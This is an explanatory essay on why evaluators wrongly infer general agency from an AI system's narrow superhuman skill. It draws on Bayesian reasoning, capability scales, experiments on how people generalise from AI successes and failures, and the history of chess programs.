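# When narrow superhuman skill misleads evaluators about general agency

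## The inference from one skill to a general agent

The skill-to-agency inference is concluding from an artificial intelligence (AI) system's success at one task that it has general agency, or a large part of it. General agency is the ability to choose steps, carry them out, recover from setbacks and reach goals across many kinds of task and setting. A narrow skill is high performance on one task, or a tight family of tasks, regardless of what else the system can do. IBM's Watson program had a very good narrow skill in playing quizzes. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but in the same contest it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) counts this among the machine errors that an elementary school student might catch.

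People have drawn this inference since the field began. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a very simple early neural network, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects other such cases, including an IBM executive's announcement that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

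Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The score shows a real skill.
2. That skill needs, or reliably comes with, abilities that serve other tasks.
3. Those abilities include planning and goals.

A system can meet one of these without meeting the next. Watson was skilled at answering quiz clues by any ordinary standard, but the executive's remark assumes that this skill brings with it an ability to read medical literature. Even a program that had that ability would not necessarily have a plan for using what it read.

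### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying ability that observers infer from it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction because people make mistakes even in languages they know well. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

Firestone uses infants and apes to explain how the distinction applies to machines. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet-show object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. An ape might fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but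 never learned the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure, it is much safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

Firestone worries mostly about failures that look worse than they are, but inferring general agency from a single skill involves the opposite problem of overrating successes. In a newsletter post, *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, Mitchell describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs. One of its important cues was the presence of a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The system's score was accurate, but it partly measured the ability to spot rulers rather than the ability to diagnose cancer. This is a failure of construct validity, because the test did not fully measure the ability it was supposed to measure.

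Transfer occurs when a system uses what it learned on one task to do better on another. Without transfer, or some common cause behind both abilities, even real skill at one task is no evidence of ability at another. People expect transfer because it is common in human learning. When Mitchell wrote in 2021, transfer was still an open problem in machine learning, with its own subfield.

When transfer is patchy, a system has a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others that look similar or easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, got 50.1% right. People get 90.1%, according to United Nations University. The two results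 may come from different models, so they are better evidence about the state of the technology in early 2026 than about any one system.

### Level and breadth are separate measurements

Measuring how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers removes a good deal of confusion. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known scale of this kind, for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale defines performance, or depth, as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality, or breadth, as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance threshold.

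| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
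| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) |

(Level 2 seems low for a program that beat two quiz champions, but Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate.)

The scale's second column is for general systems, which can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, chatbots were rated only at the lowest level of this column, though that rating is now out of date. A champion-level result in one skill moves a system up the narrow column, but people who infer general agency from that result treat it as a reason to move the system into the general column.

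In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and they replace the two columns with six grades. G.0 is no ability in any domain. G.1 is mastery of one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several domains that call on different abilities, G.4 most human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them. They grade AlphaGo as G.1, a Waymo self-driving car as G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5, the original public chatbot, as G.3.

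The objection is fair, though Morris and colleagues partly concede it. They define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a quantity, but leave open which tasks belong in the range and what share of them a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to their scale, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to fill that gap, arguing that existing tests miss much of the breadth of human cognition.

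Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade systems on autonomy, on the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and on how much they can affect their surroundings. A higher grade on one dimension does not imply a higher grade on another. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 (A.3 versus A.2) but far less breadth. The Waymo car also gets higher grades than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy and goal complexity, but it can only drive. Breadth and autonomy are therefore poor guides to each other, and general agency requires both.

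The word "agent" does not help here because it has no standard definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). The paper points out that the label may apply to a system that calls a software tool, one that pursues a multi-step objective unaided, or one that adapts over time.

### How much one success should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the inference gets its force. Let G mean that a system is general, N that it is specialised, and S that it succeeds at some impressive task. Then

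$$P(G \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(S \mid G)\,P(G) + P(S \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

Suppose an evaluator is 10% confident that a new system is general and thinks a general system would have a 90% chance of success. Suppose also that specialised systems succeed 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general and 90 of those succeed, while 900 are specialised and 9 of those succeed. General systems make up 90 of the 99 successes, so seeing a system succeed raises the evaluator's confidence that it is general from 10% to 91%.

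If specialised systems instead succeed 30% of the time, 270 of them pass along with the same 90 general ones, and the estimate rises only to 25%. If they succeed as often as general systems do, success is no evidence of generality, and the estimate stays at 10%.

The evaluator saw the same feat in each case, and the conclusion depended on P(S | N), the chance that a specialised method would also have succeeded. Evaluators usually set this number too low. One reason is that nobody has seen the specialised method before it exists. Another is that training can substitute for breadth. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without producing general reasoning ability. There is also a selection effect, because developers pick the task, work at it until the system succeeds,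 and then announce the result. The relevant number is therefore closer to the chance that somebody's specialised effort would eventually succeed, which may be quite high for a task with clear rules, plentiful data and an automatic score.

The inference can still be reasonable. If specialised methods would fail at a task 99 times in 100, success at it is strong evidence of generality, and evaluators can look for such tasks. But dividing systems into general and specialised is a simplification. On the graded scale, a victory at Go is as consistent with a G.1 system as with a G.5 system, so it rules out the least capable systems but barely distinguishes among the rest.

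### Older diagnoses of the mistake

Mitchell sorts the errors behind overconfident AI predictions into four fallacies, most of them much older than the systems that now provoke them.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The belief assumes that a first step ensures a successful last one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fallacy a theme of his long campaign against AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

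Dreyfus was right that early success does not guarantee the last step, but it can still be evidence of progress. He went further than his argument allowed when he wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. That claim now looks wrong. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 now looks like a reasonable candidate for a real first step, since general-purpose chatbots were developed from it. Deep Blue and Watson each did one kind of task superbly, whereas GPT-3 already did many kinds, often badly.

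Mitchell's next fallacy is that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". In what is now called Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly readily, while it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and moving draw on a billion years of experience accumulated in the brain and feel effortless because the machinery is so good, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top.

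In terms of Bayes' rule, the paradox explains why people misjudge P(S | N). They have no direct sense of what is hard for a specialised machine, so they substitute what is hard for a person. Chess takes people years of study, so it seems that a machine built only for chess could not master it. But the paradox's examples of what machines cannot do soon go out of date. In 2021 Mitchell put carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Two years later Morris and colleagues noted in passing that language models passed some versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's text from a person's.

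The fallacy of wishful mnemonics takes its name from a phrase the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He proposed that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in benchmark names, such as a "reading comprehension" dataset that tests one limited version of reading, and in the way developers talk. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players, and its lead researcher, David Silver, said that AlphaGo did not think it would win until near the end of a match. Both presumably knew what they meant, but a listener who takes the words literally accepts the whole third premise, that the system has goals and thoughts, without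 any evidence.

The linguist Bender (2026) makes a related complaint about the term "artificial intelligence". Bender argues that using one label for protein folding, chess, translation and chat suggests a single system that learns flexibly, when separate purpose-built systems do these jobs. This is right about AlphaFold and Stockfish but applies less well to large language models, since one model may translate, write code and chat. Evaluators have to test such a model to find out how broad its abilities are.

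The last of Mitchell's fallacies is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a system could have it without a body. Researchers disagree about this one more than about the others. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements for AGI, but allow that some cognitive abilities may depend on experience of the physical world.

### Strange intelligence

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus already doubted that narrow successes lie on a continuum that ends in general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further, doubting that there is any single line on which to rank intelligent systems. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and a more general intelligence as one that achieves a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments.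 But there are many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort and weight them. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give it a very different number. If abilities also correlate weakly with one another, any single number leaves out most of the information.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human intelligence is not a neutral standard. People learn languages easily and do abstract logic badly, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. Human minds are merely "familiar" to other humans. AI systems have a different architecture and history, so their intelligence is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with bizarre errors, sometimes within one domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which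 exceed people in some respects and fall short in others, and which may become more powerful without ever passing through a humanlike stage.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the example of adversarial images, which have been changed too slightly for a person to notice but make an image classifier give an absurd label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see.

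Neither a high score on an IQ test nor a ridiculous mistake is enough to show whether an AI system has a broad humanlike set of abilities. Bayes' rule applies to failures in the same way as to successes. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is general, and the system then fails to read a clock, a test that specialised systems fail 95% of the time. If general systems fail it only 5% of the time, the evaluator's estimate should drop to 5%. If general systems have strange gaps in their abilities and fail it half the time, the estimate should drop only to about 34%.

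This conflicts with Morris and colleagues, who write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. They soften this a few lines later, expecting the required pass rate to be below 100% because individual people's abilities are uneven too. The remaining disagreement is over how many odd failures a general system may have, and neither side gives a number.

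The case against the line is weaker at the extremes. If one system beats another on every task anyone cares about, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that chess machines and self-driving cars are "narrow in their abilities compared to us by almost any plausible metric". Their argument is strongest in the middle, for systems that are broad and uneven. How strong it is there depends on whether AI systems' abilities correlate across tasks, which is an empirical question. People's abilities do correlate, and psychologists extract a general factor from their test scores. If AI systems' abilities correlate strongly, a single number loses less information than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suppose.

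In practice, evaluators can replace a single score with a profile. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose one for awareness, which they define as a system's ability to take in, store and use information for goal-directed action. They would score each dimension separately and choose tests that suit the system's domain, much as biologists would test a crow and an octopus differently. Evaluators could then compare the profiles of a swarm of delivery robots and a language model without deciding which is smarter.

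## Why people expect one success to bring others

People can't try an AI system on every task they might give it, so they try a few and guess about the rest from the results. Since 2023, several research groups have measured these guesses. Their experiments mostly concern the second premise of the skill-to-agency inference, that a skill comes with abilities that serve other tasks. They are less relevant to whether people also assume the system has plans and goals.

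### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formally defined these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Let b(x | f) be a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees the model answer a different question, x′, and revises the estimate to b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that leads from the observed answer to the revised estimate.

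To measure it, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then showed each person a model's answer to another question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections: 57 academic and professional subjects from MMLU, and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models.

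Most random pairs of questions produced no change in people's estimates, so people don't infer general ability from just any success. To find pairs that did change minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the answers they had so far and used it to choose most of the later pairs. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified the first about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the earlier answer was right. It predicted, for example, that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. It also predicted more changes of mind after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

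These expectations matter because people use them to decide what to give a model. If t(x, f(x)) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions that are question x, the model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

A benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model. In ordinary use the mix depends on the model, so a model that is at least as good as another on every question can still have lower overall accuracy if it gets a larger share of hard questions.

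Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model soon gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. A user who sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics. If this user gives it equal numbers of problems in the three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong. The stronger model still gives more correct answers in total, so whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

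The researchers built that cost into a score for eight real models, all from 2023. For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is BERT's estimate of people's confidence, and α is the weight on wrong answers:

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong has an α of 1. One who demands 99% confidence has an α of 99. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Three of the eight models show the pattern:

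| Confidence the user demands | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%, but the reversal is small. When α is very large, the score is roughly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly on questions it failed, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a far weaker model. These numbers come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from predicted beliefs, so the safer conclusion is that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's failures than Alpaca's. That is still worrying if GPT-4's general quality encourages people to use it more.

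Some of the surprises were inconsistencies nobody would expect from a person. Llama-2 correctly calculated a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one soccer puzzle and then failed an almost identical one.

### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a specific rule behind such guesses. They call it human projection: people expect an AI system to find easy what people find easy and hard what people find hard. In their model, people credit the system with a single level of ability and judge each task's difficulty for it as

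$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for people and δ_A its real difficulty for the AI. If λ is 0, people judge the machine on its own terms. If λ is 1, they treat it as they would another person.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, defining human difficulty as the share of adult participants who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

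The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on harder problems. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones. A separate group predicted the results of a random person, and their estimates fell more steeply, from 85% to 30%. At least part of this difference seems to come from a higher opinion of machines' mathematical ability, because the estimates of the most optimistic tenth of the second group fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT. Any remaining difference might mean that people only partly apply their expectations of humans to machines.

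Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one more problem. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy. This makes sense for students, since someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones. For a system whose errors had nothing to do with human difficulty, it led participants to expect too much after a success on a hard problem and too little after a failure on an easy one.

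A field experiment shows how much harm underestimates can do. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, matches each question to a library of human-checked answers. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Some parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering that question with advice on baby food brands. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

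The strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it 75% more. When parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it, which is too few to say much about the size of the effect. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who turned away from it were giving up a good tool. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against reading too much into bizarre errors applies to these parents as much as to philosophers.

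### Expecting one ability behind many tasks

Human projection concerns how hard tasks are, but people also have expectations about which abilities go together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured these expectations with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on the difference between a test-taker's ability and a problem's difficulty. They applied it to the scores people expected to infer the abilities people had in mind.

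In January 2023, researchers had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". The AI answers came from language models that are now very old, but the researchers had picked them to match the human partners' accuracy on each topic. Any difference in expectations therefore came from what people believed about AI.

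Workers who never learned the true scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Feedback reduced this gap, but after nearly all the sets, workers with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

The workers noticed that their partners had strengths and weaknesses. For both people and AI, a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after feedback, although the real correlations were similar for both. After the first round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating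 it. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation of linked abilities a "general intelligence" bias. It would be less of a bias for systems whose abilities do correlate strongly.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a similar carry-over in a newer experiment. The researchers gave 240 Americans an AI assistant for three jobs in random order. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. When people's final estimate of its accuracy on one job was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. After accounting for people's impressions of the AI, its real accuracy on the earlier job did not help predict what they would expect on the next.

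Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which is too strict. As far as participants knew, one system was doing all three jobs, so good work on one was some evidence that its makers had built a good system. The reasonable amount of carry-over depends on how closely the abilities of such systems correlate. The experiment shows that people generalise across quite different tasks, but it can't show that they generalise too much.

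Its scripted answers also don't show how well such expectations fit the AI systems of 2026. Vafa's and Dreyfuss's teams found mismatches in models from 2023. If a newer model rarely fails at things people find easy, people who judge its abilities by what humans find difficult will make fewer mistakes, even if their habits haven't changed.

### Human-like wording and visible reasoning

If people judge machines as they judge each other, they should judge a machine more accurately when it seems less human. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two pools of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy pool and 23% of the hard one, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Their theory predicts that someone who judges the AI entirely as they would a person will never settle on this policy. After seeing the AI beat people at hard problems,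 such a person infers that it has more ability and must beat them at easy ones too.

Participants practised on 60 problems, choosing each time between a person and the AI and then seeing whether their choice succeeded. For some, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For others, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a person. At the end, 34% of the 59 people with Morgan gave it every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

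Most people with Morgan still made the right choice, so full projection doesn't describe the typical participant well after this much practice. The improvement in choices is also less certain than the drop in overuse, because an earlier sample of 309 people showed less overuse of the black box but no increase in the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard for people, and so labelled the pools by school level in the second sample. Their explanation is sensible, but they reached it after seeing the first results, and the two versions differed in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference mattered.

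Human-like wording alone seems to have very little effect on how people judge AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 participants one of three kinds of text. Two were versions of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording had little or no effect on opinions about losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, responsibility for harm, safety testing or AI's overall effect on society. The third text, which warned of the dangers of AI, did change people's opinions, so the experiment could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues mention two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of such wording on judgements of AI products.

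This is some evidence against the worry about wishful mnemonics, at least for a single reading. Years of headlines might have a larger effect. The survey also had no question about whether a system that is good at one task would be good at another, so it doesn't contradict the result with Morgan.

Many recent models also display a chain of reasoning before their answer, and this looks much more like human thought than a name or a verb does. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that displayed reasoning raised participants' agreement with an AI from 88.7% to about 90%. When participants had important information that they knew the AI lacked, agreement rose from 77.3% to 81.3%. Longer reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning.

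Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked at right and wrong answers separately. They showed high school graduates answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to university entrance problems that were too hard for the participants to check. Half the answers were wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply these rates of acceptance:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
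|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning mostly increased their acceptance of right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly, but with 25 people in each group, and so only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, that increase could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct therefore seems too strong. Summaries, which are what the leading companies show their users, had little effect.

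Both experiments measured trust in single answers. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that seeing a machine apparently reason may also lead users to credit it with abilities that nobody has tested, because in people the capacity for reasoning serves many tasks. The paper calls this error the fallacy of composition. A hospital might assume, for example, that a model which detects pneumonia in chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment to support it, and none of the studies here measured whether visible reasoning makes people expect a wider range of skills.

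### Why experience corrects expectations slowly

Even unbiased users would have trouble learning where an uneven system works. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why with an economic model that represents the range of possible tasks as a bridge and the tasks the AI has mastered as its pylons. Between pylons, the AI has to guess, and its guesses become less reliable as the gap gets longer.

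Suppose the bridge alternates between gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap they experience is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre gaps between its pylons, the average gap is 5 metres. Someone who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from that average that the bridge is safe. A walker spends 80% of the distance on the 8-metre gaps, so the average gap weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference between the two averages the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random positions, the average experienced gap is exactly twice the ordinary average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still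 spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Similarly, a model can get much better while its abilities remain just as uneven.

The paradox only affects scores that count every gap equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give 6.8 metres directly. Real users also choose their tasks, often because they expect the system to do well at them. Even so, no average can show users whether they are near a pylon. Users who could see the pylons would cross the short gaps and avoid the long ones, so they could benefit from a system that is too unreliable to use without that knowledge.

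Users have to learn by trial and error which tasks an AI does reliably. Gans shows mathematically that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Experiments suggest that people learn even more slowly than this. Within each job, Biswas and colleagues' participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. In the last of four rounds, Kelly and colleagues' workers still misjudged the AI's strengths and weaknesses on individual topics.

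### Whether expert evaluators do better

Nearly all of this evidence comes from online studies of members of the public. Kelly and colleagues explicitly leave the study of experts to future work, and other evidence about experts is indirect.

Knowing more about AI did not obviously reduce the carry-over between tasks in the experiment with three jobs. The carry-over was almost the same after Biswas and colleagues controlled for participants' AI literacy, and people with higher literacy began with slightly higher expectations of the AI. The literacy scores came from a questionnaire, however, and few of the participants are likely to have tested AI systems for a living.

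Professionals in other fields also misjudge AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which access to GPT-4 made consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another, good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. But Lack and colleagues cite an experiment on skin diagnosis in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than lay people did. Doctors can check a diagnosis against their own knowledge, which helps them catch a wrong answer but doesn't necessarily help them predict what else the system can do.

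Professional evaluators know how developers train systems for particular tasks, so they should have a better idea of how often a specialised method would succeed. Yet the overconfident predictions that Mitchell collected came largely from researchers and executives who also knew this. Those examples were selected, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. None of these studies tested professional evaluators, so it is still unclear whether their knowledge of training makes their predictions more accurate. Giving Vafa and colleagues' survey to a few hundred of them would be a cheap way to start finding out.

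## What chess and Go programs could and could not do

If only a general mind could master some task, a single success at it would prove that a system was general, because the probability of a narrow system succeeding, P(S | N) in Bayes' rule, would be zero. For decades, chess looked like such a task to some of the people who knew computers best.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares suit a digital machine. People also generally believed that skilful chess required thinking, so a good program would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

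Shannon expected the methods of computer chess to help engineers build machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages and making logical deductions. He did not suggest that the chess program itself would do any of these things.

The economist Herbert Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Simon also gave the best-known explanation of why this would matter, saying that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but others trace it to a paper that Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote about their own chess program. The Chessprogramming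 wiki's *Allen Newell* dates that paper to 1958.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they "will not be exclusively chess programs". They would be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes this forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

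Shannon's practical reasons for choosing chess were its exact rules, its clear goal and a board that is easy to turn into numbers. These features make chess convenient to program, but they also let a machine get far in the game without any other ability.

### How a chess program picks a move

Shannon's method needs a way to score positions and a way to look ahead. His example of a scoring formula, or evaluation function, was

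$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and also has five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 0.5 = +2.5, an advantage of about two and a half pawns.

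The formula is useless in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures. So the program has to look ahead, using a procedure called minimax, which assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores in this table are illustrative.

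| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +5 | 0 | −6 |

Move B could win a queen, but only if Black blunders. The program takes the minimum of each row and then the maximum of those minimums, so it plays A. In symbols, it chooses the move i that gives

$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

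where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j. To look further ahead, the program adds more alternating layers of maximums and minimums.

The program doesn't have to score all nine positions. Once it has calculated that A guarantees +1 and found the −7 reply to B, it can skip B's last reply, because B is already worse than A. It can drop C after scoring one reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer by scoring only six positions.

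Chess programs need shortcuts because the number of possible positions grows so fast with each move. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions. Shannon estimated that even a machine scoring one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes per move. Searching to the end of the game would take more than 10⁹⁰ years.

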